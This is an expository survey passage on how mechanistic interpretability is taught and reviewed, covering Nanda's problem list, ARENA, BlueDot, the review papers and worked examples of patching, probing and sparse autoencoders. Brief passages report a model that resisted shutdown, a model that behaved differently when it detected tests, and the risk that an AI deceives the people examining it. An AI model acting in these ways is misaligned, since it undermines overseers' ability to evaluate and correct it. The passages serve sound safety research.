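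The guide includes a test for most steps. After learning the basics of machine learning, the reader should be able to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After Callum McDougall's tutorial on induction heads and TransformerLens (Nanda's software library for examining language models), the reader should understand 80% of the solutions. Nanda recommends spending at least a third of the time writing code, since a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes.

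From there, readers can replicate a paper, choose a research problem or read more widely. Nanda provides an annotated list of his favourite papers and advises studying a few deeply rather than skimming many. He wrote a new version of the list in 2024 and a new guide for beginners in 2025.

Beginners therefore learned the field largely through one person's vocabulary, software and taste in problems. Nanda acknowledged this and told readers to look for other researchers' opinions too. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he starred the problems that excited him most and said his choices depended entirely on his own taste. He counted perhaps three published circuits in language models that researchers understood well, and wanted at least 20. He knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer.

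The list is longer than its title suggests, because many problems have several parts. Jay Bailey, a reader, made the first spreadsheet of it so that people could sort the problems by difficulty. A later spreadsheet, which happens to have the same title as the 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues, has 339 rows.

| Topic | Rows | An example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Find a neuron whose behaviour a simple program can match | B |
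| Circuits in real language models | 38 | Explain how a model counts the objects in a sentence | B |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | Explain how a small model sorts a list of fixed length | A |
| Superposition | 45 | Find out how a model tells apart the meanings of one neuron | B |
| Training | 38 | Measure how fine-tuning affects performance on the original data | A |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | Find cases where removing part of a model misleads the researcher | A |
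| Image models | 18 | Write a curve detector by hand | C |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Explain a small model trained to act in a grid world | B |
| Features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that distinguish a bat that flies from one used in sport | A |

The grades are rough guesses at difficulty. Nanda thought a beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, and a B problem probably in several weeks or more. C problems are harder or vaguer and could occupy an intern for two or three months. D problems are ambitious ideas that someone would first have to turn into a project. In the spreadsheet, 64 rows have an A, 169 a B, 91 a C and 15 a D, so more than two-thirds are supposedly within a beginner's reach. That share is somewhat too high because Nanda often gave a range, such as B to C, and for the first two topics the spreadsheet usually has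 only the easier grade.

Some of the problems continue work from the earlier texts. One is to find out whether adding an MLP layer fixes the flaw in skip-trigrams. Another is to apply feature attribution, the main tool of the first wave, to circuits that researchers already understand. Nine involve finding cases where a standard technique fails. The list taught newcomers by leaving problems open, as the scientific classics Kuhn described did, but more explicitly.

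### One problem, from statement to first experiment

One of the B problems is to explain how a language model chooses the right pronoun. Nanda suggests the prompt "Lina is a great friend, isn't", which should be followed by "she" but contains no pronoun itself. His posts contain enough advice to plan the first experiment.

1. **Learn when the model succeeds.** The student tries many names and wordings and looks for cases where the model gets it wrong. If it only manages a few common names, there may be no general mechanism to find.
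2. **Choose two matching prompts.** "Mary is a great friend, isn't" and "John is a great friend, isn't" have the same length and differ in one word, and each has a one-word answer.
3. **Choose a measure.** The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Suppose that after the Mary prompt "she" scores 16 and "he" scores 13, a difference of +3, which makes "she" about 20 times as likely as "he". After the John prompt the difference is −3. Anything that merely tells the model to expect a pronoun raises both scores equally and drops out of the difference.
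4. **Swap one part at a time.** The student runs the Mary prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with its output on the John prompt. This is activation patching, a type of causal intervention. If the difference falls from +3 to −1, the swap has covered four of the six points between the two prompts, so the head probably carries much of the information about the name. If the difference stays at +3, the student moves on to the next head.

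Because the residual stream is a sum, the student can also calculate how much each head's output adds to the score of "she" and how much to the score of "he". This works best for late layers, whose output reaches the final scores most directly.

Nanda warns that beginners often invent an elaborate explanation when a dull one would do. Here the dull explanation is a skip-trigram, "Mary … isn't she", which a one-layer model could learn. The student can test it with "Mary's brother is a great friend, isn't". If the model prefers "he", it must do more than link "Mary" with "she", but if it still prefers "she", the skip-trigram may fully explain its behavior. Nanda also provides twelve toy models with one to four layers, and recommends starting with the smallest model that can do the task.

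Removing an attention head and measuring the drop in performance can underestimate the head's importance. When researchers remove an important head from the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, a later head partly compensates for the loss. Nanda included this complication in the problem list as a starting point for further research, so beginners learned the method together with a case where it fails.

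### How many problems people took up, and how long the list lasted

The spreadsheet has columns for finished work and for people working on a problem. At least 12 of the 339 rows have an entry in one of these columns. Two of the 12 appear to point to existing work, and five belong to the same person. All the clearly dated entries fall between April 2023 and April 2024.

This is a minimum and probably far below the true number, because people could work on a problem without telling anyone, and those who wanted to register had to leave a comment and wait for approval. Still, the spreadsheet can't be used to show that the list directed much of the field's research. The list may have had more influence on what beginners thought a good problem looked like, but the spreadsheet doesn't measure that.

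On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list's introduction, calling the list "fairly out of date". He no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. It also didn't discuss sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day. He described the list as two years old, but it dated from December 2022, about 19 months earlier.

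Nineteen months is short compared with the six years over which Molnar's textbook kept nearly all its methods. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a list of open problems should shrink as people solve them, but Nanda said the list left out a newer line of work, not that its problems had been solved.

That line of work changed what many researchers wanted to study. The largest topic, with 63 rows, consists mostly of searches for interesting neurons and questions about how they behave. A sparse autoencoder looks for features that may be spread across many neurons, so a researcher who trusts it has less reason to study neurons one by one. Many of these questions were dropped from one list to the next without being answered, which suggests that the field was not yet stable in 2022.

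The problem of neurons with several meanings lasted longer than the proposed approaches to it. In 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network so that each such neuron became several pure features. Nanda's list has a group of problems about getting rid of superposition, where he suggests, among other things, training a language model with a far wider MLP layer. Researchers use sparse autoencoders for much the same purpose, without changing the model itself. The list may have gone out of date sooner because a single active researcher wrote it, based on what he found exciting in one particular winter, but as its only author he could also say plainly when he had changed his mind.

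### The ARENA exercises

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training programme in London whose exercises are free online. McDougall wrote much of the material, which builds on a Redwood Research bootcamp and a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton. An early version of the programme aimed to give students at least 240 hours of study. They spent five days on prerequisites and eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability.

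Students write most of the components themselves. In the fundamentals chapter of ARENA 2.0, they program the convolution operations that image networks use, then build a residual network and load trained weights into it. The notes of one self-organised study group, *ARENA: AI interpretability*, also list ray tracing, backpropagation and two kinds of image generator in this chapter. In the next chapter, students build a transformer from scratch before trying to interpret one. Later chapters cover reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models.

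*How ARENA course material gets made* explains how a paper becomes exercises. The course writer first replicates the paper, then works out which ideas each piece of code required and designs exercises that test one idea at a time. Diagrams drawn during the replication go into the explanations. This teaches a new result efficiently and guarantees that the code runs. But a student can reproduce a paper's graphs perfectly and still accept a wrong interpretation of them, as some data scientists who used SHAP did.

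ARENA grew considerably in early 2026. *New ARENA material* (2026) announces eight sets of exercises, each with one or two days of work. Three belong to the interpretability chapter:

- In the set on linear probes, students train simple classifiers to read information from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true.
- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Students write the code that runs one.
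- An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced one another, and the output, on a particular text. Students calculate the links themselves, remove the weak ones and only then use a ready-made library.

The other five sets form a new chapter called Alignment Science. In one, students examine models that start to misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In another, they test whether a model that resisted being switched off had a worrying motive or was merely confused. Much of the chapter is about behaviour, but it also uses interpretability, for instance when students alter a model's activations to change its personality.

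The announcement doesn't mention dropping any exercise sets. Building a transformer is still the recommended preparation for all the new material, and the introduction to mechanistic interpretability is useful for some of it. The writer split the long set on sparse autoencoders into one on individual autoencoders and one on circuits built from their features. ARENA 3.0 named generative models and training at scale among its advanced topics, but neither has its own chapter in the later outline. The old website is also being phased out.

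The advice on how to study has changed more than the core exercises. Earlier versions told students not to use GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, because they needed to work through calculations such as attention themselves. In 2026 the course writer leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This makes students less likely to discover what they have failed to understand, which was the original reason for writing everything by hand. One new exercise, in which students work out why an experiment failed, is meant to preserve some of that benefit.

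The course has lasted better than the problem list, partly because its foundations cover how transformers work rather than which research question is most exciting. Most of its exercise sets don't depend on one another, so its designers can also add a topic without rewriting the rest.

### BlueDot's unit

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, teaches the subject in much less time. Its *Unit 6* allows two hours for five required readings. One is *Zoom In*, and two others introduce the field and explain the search for features with a single meaning. The last two are *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which collects ways the research could make AI safer, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

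So students read an attack on the field's purpose in the same week as its introductory texts, but a student who learned SHAP from a manual might never have come across Rudin's attack on post-hoc explanation.

BlueDot also lists 21 optional readings, including Nanda's getting-started guide, ARENA, the paper on indirect object identification and two papers on sparse autoencoders. These overlap enough with what Nanda and ARENA recommend to suggest that a canon was forming, though the lists aren't independent, because BlueDot sends students to both Nanda and ARENA.

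The required criticism mainly concerns whether interpretability would be useful for safety. The readings that deal most directly with whether an explanation is correct are optional. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* describes how a neuron can seem to have one clear meaning on one collection of texts and a different one on another. Another optional reading introduces causal scrubbing, a method for testing a proposed circuit by replacing the activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. A student with only two hours could finish the unit with a well-informed opinion on whether the field is worthwhile without seeing how one of its explanations can go wrong.

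## Review papers and books on mechanistic interpretability

Nanda's guide and the ARENA exercises teach beginners how to do mechanistic interpretability, while reviews define the field and organize its findings. Most reviews came out after beginners already had plenty of material to work through.

### Reviews from 2022 to 2024

Räuker and colleagues surveyed research on the inner structure of neural networks in 2022. They sorted methods by the part of the network each helps explain, such as weights, neurons or internal representations. Four more reviews followed in 2024, and each divided the subject differently.

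Bereska and Gavves focused on methods that might make AI safer and tried to fit the field's concepts into one taxonomy. Ferrando and colleagues wrote a technical primer on transformer language models and their known mechanisms. Rai and colleagues covered the same models for beginners and organised their review by research task. Mueller and colleagues organised theirs by the internal unit, such as a neuron or a direction, that researchers alter to test what causes a behaviour.

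Four reviews appeared in one year, which is a lot for a field with so few journal papers. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only isolated works from 2010 to 2022, and 23 in 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" alone returned 960 works for 2024.

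The figure of 23 is much too low to measure the amount of research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that mechanistic researchers published a lot on blogs and forums, which the database leaves out, and that others do mechanistic work without using the name. Searching for the phrase alone also returns unrelated papers, because biologists and engineers have long given mechanistic explanations in their own fields. The counts are better evidence of when the name reached academic journals, which was several years after the Circuits articles.

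### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in 2024 that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in several senses. The narrowest covers only studies that make causal claims about a model's internals, while a broader technical sense covers any study of the internals. Others use the word for the work of a particular community, so a paper counts as mechanistic largely because of who wrote it, and some now use it for interpretability research in general.

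Suppose a linguist finds that a layer's activations differ between singular and plural nouns but doesn't alter them to see the effect. Her study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. It also isn't mechanistic in the community sense if she has no connection with the researchers who write for the Transformer Circuits Thread.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, drawing on Saphra and Wiegreffe, recount the history behind the community sense of "mechanistic interpretability". Mechanistic researchers started with image models and discussed their work on sites such as LessWrong. Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were trying to interpret transformers, mostly unaware of the mechanistic group. After the mechanistic researchers turned to transformers too and began to engage with academia, NLP researchers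 accused them of rediscovering methods that NLP had already adopted and refined. The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the quarrel eventually led both groups to re-examine their methods.

The NLP researchers had a point. Barez and colleagues describe a large body of work from 2016 to 2019 on what information a language model's layers contain. Belinkov and Glass reviewed the analysis of such models in 2019, a year before *Zoom In*. Barez and colleagues also compare the search for circuits with work from the 1990s, when researchers turned recurrent networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. That work is closely related to the rule extraction research missing from the explainable AI canon.

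Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that AI safety was the common goal of the two communities, but this is doubtful for the older one. Its early studies tested, for example, whether a layer's activations reveal a sentence's length or a word's syntactic category, which a linguist might want to know for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Later reviewers responded to the confusion by writing definitions of their own, and these still differ.

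| Review | What makes research mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues (2025) | It investigates the mechanisms that let a network generalise |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) | It translates a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand |
| Barez and colleagues (2026) | It deals with a model's internals and makes causal claims based on interventions |

These definitions can conflict over steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more polite. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, work with steering vectors can count as mechanistic because it intervenes on the model's internals. It seems to fall outside Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition because it doesn't produce an algorithm, although their taxonomy has a class for interventions. For Sharkey and colleagues,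 understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A steering vector found by trial and error would show little understanding in that sense, even if it worked.

### Whether a probe counts

Probing is the most widely used borderline case. A probe is a simple classifier of the kind ARENA students train. If it can predict from a model's activations whether a noun is plural, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

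Sharkey and colleagues include probes in mechanistic interpretability. They place them under an approach they call concept-based, in which researchers start with a human concept and look for the components that represent it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability and that people now often classify it as mechanistic. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, present probes as an earlier technique whose limits mechanistic interpretability was meant to overcome. Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own but accept it when researchers then alter the activations.

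Barez and colleagues explain how to move from weaker to stronger evidence. A flexible probe can learn almost anything, so researchers also train one on random labels as a control. If a probe identifies plural nouns with 95% accuracy and the control reaches 60%, the difference of 35 percentage points is the probe's selectivity. If the control had reached 92%, researchers would learn very little about the model from the probe's success.

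In a method called amnesic probing, researchers then remove the information and watch the model's behaviour. If h is the activation and w is the direction that the probe relies on, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so only the part along w is removed. If the model now writes "the dogs barks" more often, it was using the information. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the information, because another part of the network may hold a copy.

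The reviewers seem to disagree only about which methods belong to the field, not about any of these facts. Researchers who surveyed explainable AI disagreed in the same way about how to classify LIME. The classification still matters to students, because someone who learns that probing is a mechanistic method may wrongly think that finding information in a layer explains what the model does with it.

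### Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, released in January 2025, is the fullest account of what researchers did not know at the time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled it on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Sharkey and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. Its 29 authors include Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and several universities. They describe the text as a synthesis that does not necessarily reflect the views of any one of them.

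Sharkey and colleagues first argue that people can't work out how a network solves a problem by thinking about how they would solve it themselves. One of their examples is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 12. A small transformer instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Roughly, it treats the numbers as angles and combines them with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A full turn brings an angle back to its starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate subtraction step.

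For Sharkey and colleagues, reverse engineering anything, whether an engine, a computer program or a neural network, generally takes three steps:

1. **Decomposition:** researchers divide the network into simpler parts. The obvious candidates are neurons, attention heads and layers, but single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers. Researchers therefore look for better parts, for example with sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.
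2. **Description:** they form a hypothesis about what each part does. It can concern what makes the part active, or what effect the part has on later computation.
3. **Validation:** they test the hypothesis. If it fails, they have to improve either the description or the decomposition.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and calls it a weekday feature. She adds it to the model's activations on "The meeting is on", expecting weekday names to become more likely, but month names become more likely too. Perhaps her description was too narrow and the feature represents dates in general. Or perhaps it combines two features that she should have separated. She can't tell from the failed test whether the description or the decomposition was wrong, which is one reason the lack of a solid theory of decomposition matters.

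In the concept-based approach, the researcher instead starts with a concept, such as that of a weekday, and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it. She knows what she is looking for, so what she finds is easier to describe. But she needs carefully chosen examples to define the concept, and she will miss anything in the model for which people have no concept. The second limitation is serious if networks solve problems in alien ways, as Sharkey and colleagues believe.

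Sharkey and colleagues divide the open problems into three classes. Problems of methods and foundations include everything described so far and the automation of research. Problems of application concern possible uses of the results, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting how it will act in new situations, or learning things from it about the world that humans don't yet know. Socio-technical problems include how to turn technical results into tools for AI policy, and social and philosophical questions about the field.

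### From the 2022 list to the 2025 review

Nanda wrote the 2022 problem list alone and the 2025 review with 28 others, so comparing the two is a fair way to look for changes in what researchers wanted to know. The list consists of small projects and the review of broad directions, so their topics can be roughly matched but their individual problems can't.

| Topic in the 2022 list | Rows | Closest topic in the 2025 review |
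|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 45 | Decomposing networks, including by sparse dictionary learning |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | Validating descriptions; automating research |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | Circuit discovery, as a case study |
| Training | 38 | Predicting which capabilities arise during training |
| Image models and reinforcement learning | 40 | Studying a broader range of models |
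| Toy language models and algorithmic tasks | 56 | None of their own |
| Features in language models | 63 | Describing what components do, but not by searching single neurons |

The 2025 review gives superposition more prominence than the 2022 list did. It mostly omits the cataloguing of individual neurons and small models, which made up about a third of the 2022 list. It still uses small models as evidence, as with modular addition.

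The questions also became more basic. In 2022 Nanda suggested looking for neurons that distinguish the two kinds of bat. By 2025 he and his co-authors were asking what the parts of a network are, and they gave evidence that neurons are the wrong answer. Problems that assume neurons are meaningful remain unsolved, and that assumption is now in doubt.

The change is partly due to readership. Nanda wrote for beginners who wanted a project they could start soon, whereas the review was meant to help the field decide what to prioritise, so its questions were bound to be broader. That is also why only the review covers policy and philosophy. But readership doesn't explain the doubts about neurons, which had evidently grown since *Zoom In*.

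### Reviews from November 2025 to July 2026

In November 2025 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka presented mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI and classified its methods as post-hoc and specific to one kind of model. They sorted the methods by scope (from a single neuron to a circuit), by task (such as locating a feature or discovering a circuit) and by whether the researcher only observes the network or also intervenes in it.

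Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definitions show how hard the basic terms are to define. They describe a feature as a direction in the network's activations, and a circuit as a set of features linked by weights. But their formal definition makes a circuit part of a graph whose nodes are neurons. The two definitions agree only if each feature has its own neuron, which they explain in the same passage is usually not the case. If one neuron responds to both cats and cars, the formal definition treats it as a single node, while the verbal one would require at least two.

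*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, uses a more practical classification scheme. It labels each paper by the object studied, the method used to find it and the method used to change it. For example, a study might find attention heads by measuring their causal effect and then strengthen or weaken their output. A paper that only analyses or monitors a model gets a dash in place of the third label. The scheme suits engineers who want to alter a model's behaviour, but it makes research done purely for understanding look incomplete.

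Sawant and Krejčí followed in July 2026 with a scoping review, which maps the research in a field. They set their selection rules in advance, accepting work from 2018 to 2026 on transformers and related models, with an emphasis on the last two years, and excluding methods that don't look inside the model. They then read the full texts to check that each method gave "actionable insights" into internal mechanisms. As is usual in scoping reviews, they did not formally assess the quality of the studies. Their review is therefore useful for finding tools but a poor guide to which ones work. Their selection process might also have excluded studies that found a method worked poorly.

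Sawant and Krejčí also state some ideas more firmly than earlier authors did. One is the claim, now called the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues presented it as speculative in 2020, and in 2025 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still wrote about what would follow if it were true. By July 2026, Sawant and Krejčí were calling it a fundamental premise of the field, without which efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure".

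The last claim is too strong. If every network had its own circuits, researchers could not transfer findings from one to another and would have far more work to do. But someone who has to check a single model that millions of people use could still learn a great deal by studying it. Universality would make the field's results more general, so there is good reason to hope it's true, but that isn't evidence for it.

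The three steps of reverse engineering (decomposition, description and validation) spread in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues proposed them in January 2025 to organise open problems. Eighteen months later, Sawant and Krejčí described the same cycle as how mechanistic interpretability usually proceeds. The repetition does little harm, since the steps are close to common sense. But students may infer from the wording that the procedure is established, when Sharkey and colleagues were mainly listing what goes wrong at each step.

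### Six research orientations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez and colleagues is the longest of these reviews, at over 180 pages with its appendices. Its authors include Saphra, who had criticised the loose use of "mechanistic". They ask whether understanding how models work makes those models safer, and say that many researchers have assumed so but that the assumption is largely untested.

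They now divide the field into six "orientations", research programmes with their own goals and assumptions, rather than presenting it as one programme. They rate each orientation on several criteria, including how well it scales and how well it would stand up to a model that deceives its examiners.

| Orientation | Main aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety work without complete understanding | High | Medium |
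| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling what training produces | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis on a scale people couldn't manage | Medium | Low |

The first two differ in how much understanding they require. As an example of pragmatic work, Barez and colleagues cite a study of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of being tested. Researchers used a steering vector to suppress this awareness and observed the model's behaviour. They didn't find out exactly how it recognises a test, and for their purpose they didn't need to. Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that only a full account can rule out some other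 hidden mechanism. But the programme's high rating for robustness applies to its goal, since present tools are far from giving such an account of any large model.

Automated research can examine millions of features. In one well-known procedure, a language model reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes an explanation, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model uses only this explanation to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the explanation's score. People don't have to check each feature, but the model that writes the explanations may make the same mistake in all of them.

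Developmental research relies more on mathematics. One of its measures, the local learning coefficient λ, reflects how many settings of a network's weights near a trained solution have almost as low a loss (the error that training reduces). As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and works best at θ = 0. If its loss is θ², keeping the loss within ε requires θ to lie within √ε of zero, so the range of acceptable weights is V(ε) = 2ε<sup>1/2</sup> and the coefficient λ is 1/2. If its loss is θ⁴, the loss is flatter near zero, V(ε) = 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the range is 0.02 wide with the first loss and 0.2 with the second. A lower λ indicates a solution that is effectively simpler, because the weights don't have to be set as precisely. Researchers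 track λ during training to spot stages in the model's development that the loss alone might not reveal.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the six orientations overlap. A team that uses a simple probe as an early warning during training is working both pragmatically and across time, and researchers in any of the other orientations could automate their methods. The list is probably more useful for understanding why researchers disagree about priorities than for sorting papers.

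### Evaluation, notation and peer review

Barez and colleagues consider evaluation and the lack of safety benchmarks the field's most pressing problems. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and how few features they use, but judge circuits by how faithfully they account for a behaviour, so the results are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose judging all methods on the same five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

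To test the explanation that two attention heads copy the surname "Brandt", a researcher can switch the heads off to see whether they are necessary. She can also insert their output on the original text into a run on a text without the name, to see whether they are sufficient to produce the name. The explanation may pass both tests and still be incomplete, if other heads copy the surname in texts she hasn't tried. Whether humans can interpret the explanation depends at least partly on whether they can use it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which is close to a test Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

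The framework is a proposal, and Barez and colleagues say that turning it into shared benchmarks remains an open problem. Researchers in explainable AI had not agreed on how to judge an explanation either.

Other parts of the survey are closer to a textbook. An appendix gives one set of symbols for the whole text and notes where different branches of research use the same symbol differently. For example, λ is the local learning coefficient in one place and the penalty that keeps features sparse in another. Barez and colleagues also released code notebooks for reproducing key findings, so a newcomer could use the survey somewhat like the ARENA exercises.

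One review prints its citations in two colours, orange for formally published work and green for work without formal peer review, such as preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. It notes that green work isn't necessarily worse, and that some of it comes from leading organisations with thorough internal review. The colours are particularly helpful in this field, because a student reading a plain reference list could easily mistake a blog post for independently reviewed research.

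### How soon a new method enters a survey

Barez and colleagues set out to cover popular methods up to mid-2026. One of the newest is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed it to identify which words a model's intermediate activations dispose it to say.

An older method, the logit lens, reads an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. This can mislead, because later layers may transform the activation before the model produces a word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measure how a small change in the intermediate activation affects the final activation, and average this over many texts and positions. They multiply the intermediate activation by the resulting matrix, J, before reading it.

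Suppose an activation has two numbers, and in the last layer the first stands for "Paris" and the second for "London". The logit lens decodes an intermediate activation of (1, 0) as "Paris". But if later layers turn each unit of the first number into two units of the second, multiplying (1, 0) by the Jacobian J gives (0, 2), which the Jacobian lens decodes as "London".

The method is limited to reading single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long word like "photoperiodism" may show up only as "photo". It also works best in the middle of the network, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 meant roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

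Anthropic announced the work on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that the report was still changing in late May and early June, partly in response to their questions. Barez and colleagues give the Jacobian lens its own section and cite an August blog post with a correction for early layers. The method was therefore covered in a survey within a few months of its first publication, whereas SHAP got its own chapter in Molnar's book only after about five years.

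Such speed keeps a survey current but leaves others little time to test a method. Barez and colleagues write that the Jacobian lens is useful for analysing tasks with several steps of reasoning, but they cite the study that introduced it. Molnar's rule of covering only established methods would have excluded the lens, but their book would then have covered less current research. They partly make up for the limited testing by discussing each method's limitations and marking work that has not been peer reviewed.

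### The open problems of 2026

Barez and colleagues end with a section on open problems. Several of its topics carry over from the 2025 review, including how to validate explanations and whether the methods work on other kinds of model. Two other topics are more basic: when anyone needs mechanistic understanding at all, given that other safety measures may improve, and what it would mean to have understood a network when several descriptions fit the same evidence.

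They also discuss what they call proxy fidelity. To study a model, researchers often build a more readable substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, and look for mechanisms there. But two systems can behave alike and work differently, as the two ways of building an induction head show. The original model may therefore contain mechanisms for deception even if researchers find no sign of them in the substitute.

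Newer model designs add to the difficulty. Many recent language models replace each block of neurons with a group of smaller blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each activation. Some models have 8 experts in a layer and others 256 or more. If a researcher swaps one activation to measure its effect, a method called activation patching, the router in a later layer may choose different experts, and she can't easily tell whether the swapped activation or the new experts changed the output. Beginners usually learn this method on models like GPT-2 Small, which have no experts.

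Over four years, the published questions moved from what a particular neuron does, to what the parts of a network are, to what counts as understanding a network. Barez and colleagues say the field's scope and standards are still evolving, and they mention recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. Olah and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, when they compared the field to a science without a paradigm. There is far more to teach now than there was then, but reviewers are not noticeably more confident about the foundations.

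### Books

In January 2026, Taras Tsugrii self-published *First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tsugrii, 2026), a free online book that he also released as a series on Substack. The book has 15 chapters and takes about five hours to read. He wrote it mainly for software engineers, and readers need some Python and basic linear algebra but no calculus.

Tsugrii begins with the transformer and its residual stream, continues with features, superposition and circuits, and then teaches sparse autoencoders, attribution, activation patching and ablation (removing a part of the model). One chapter is a complete case study of induction heads. Barez and colleagues also use induction heads as a case study, in three separate sections, and Sawant and Krejčí treat them as a central example. These works were written for quite different readers but share a worked example and much the same concepts,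 which is good evidence that the field had a canon by 2026.

Review papers and books on mechanistic interpretability don't yet share a notation. Tsugrii writes x for an activation and h for the index of an attention head. Barez and colleagues write h for an activation and x for an input text. A student can adjust in minutes, but must translate the symbols before copying a formula from one text to the other.

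Tsugrii tells readers never to trust unvalidated claims and to ask what would make an explanation wrong. Yet the two-and-a-half-hour route he recommends to people interested in safety leaves out the chapters on patching and ablation, the main ways to check an explanation. The route includes the chapter on open problems, so these readers will learn that the field has difficulties, but not how to test a claim about a circuit.

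The book is one engineer's introduction, and nothing on its opening page suggests that specialists reviewed it. The top of the page gives the publication date as 14 January 2026, while the bottom gives the last update as January 2025, a mistake that a publisher's editor would probably have caught. Molnar's self-published online book on explainable AI also came early in its field, but he has kept revising it for years, and readers have had time to find mistakes in it.

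No academic publisher seems to have issued a textbook devoted to mechanistic interpretability, though the evidence is indirect. Barez and colleagues name eight earlier overviews that they build on, all surveys or primers, and the reviews that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list are also articles. Both lists could be missing a recent or little-known textbook, but people surveying the field would probably mention a standard one.

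## Later tests of the methods taught in mechanistic interpretability

The ARENA exercises, BlueDot's reading list and Tsugrii's book all cover sparse autoencoders. This method is a good test of the second wave's teaching material because researchers adopted it quickly and only later compared it with much simpler alternatives.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a simple version. It takes an activation x from a language model and computes

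c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = M<sup>T</sup>c

Each row of the matrix M is a feature, a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. The list b holds one offset per feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result c gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation, which is the sum of the features multiplied by their strengths. M usually has more rows than x has numbers, because researchers suspect that models represent more features than they have neurons. Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss

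L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. Researchers choose α to set the penalty's weight.

Suppose a French legal text produces the activation (3, 4), and the autoencoder's three features are "legal" (1, 0), "French" (0, 1) and "French legal text" (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.4, the autoencoder could represent the text in several ways.

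| Strength of "legal" | Strength of "French" | Strength of "French legal text" | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.96 |

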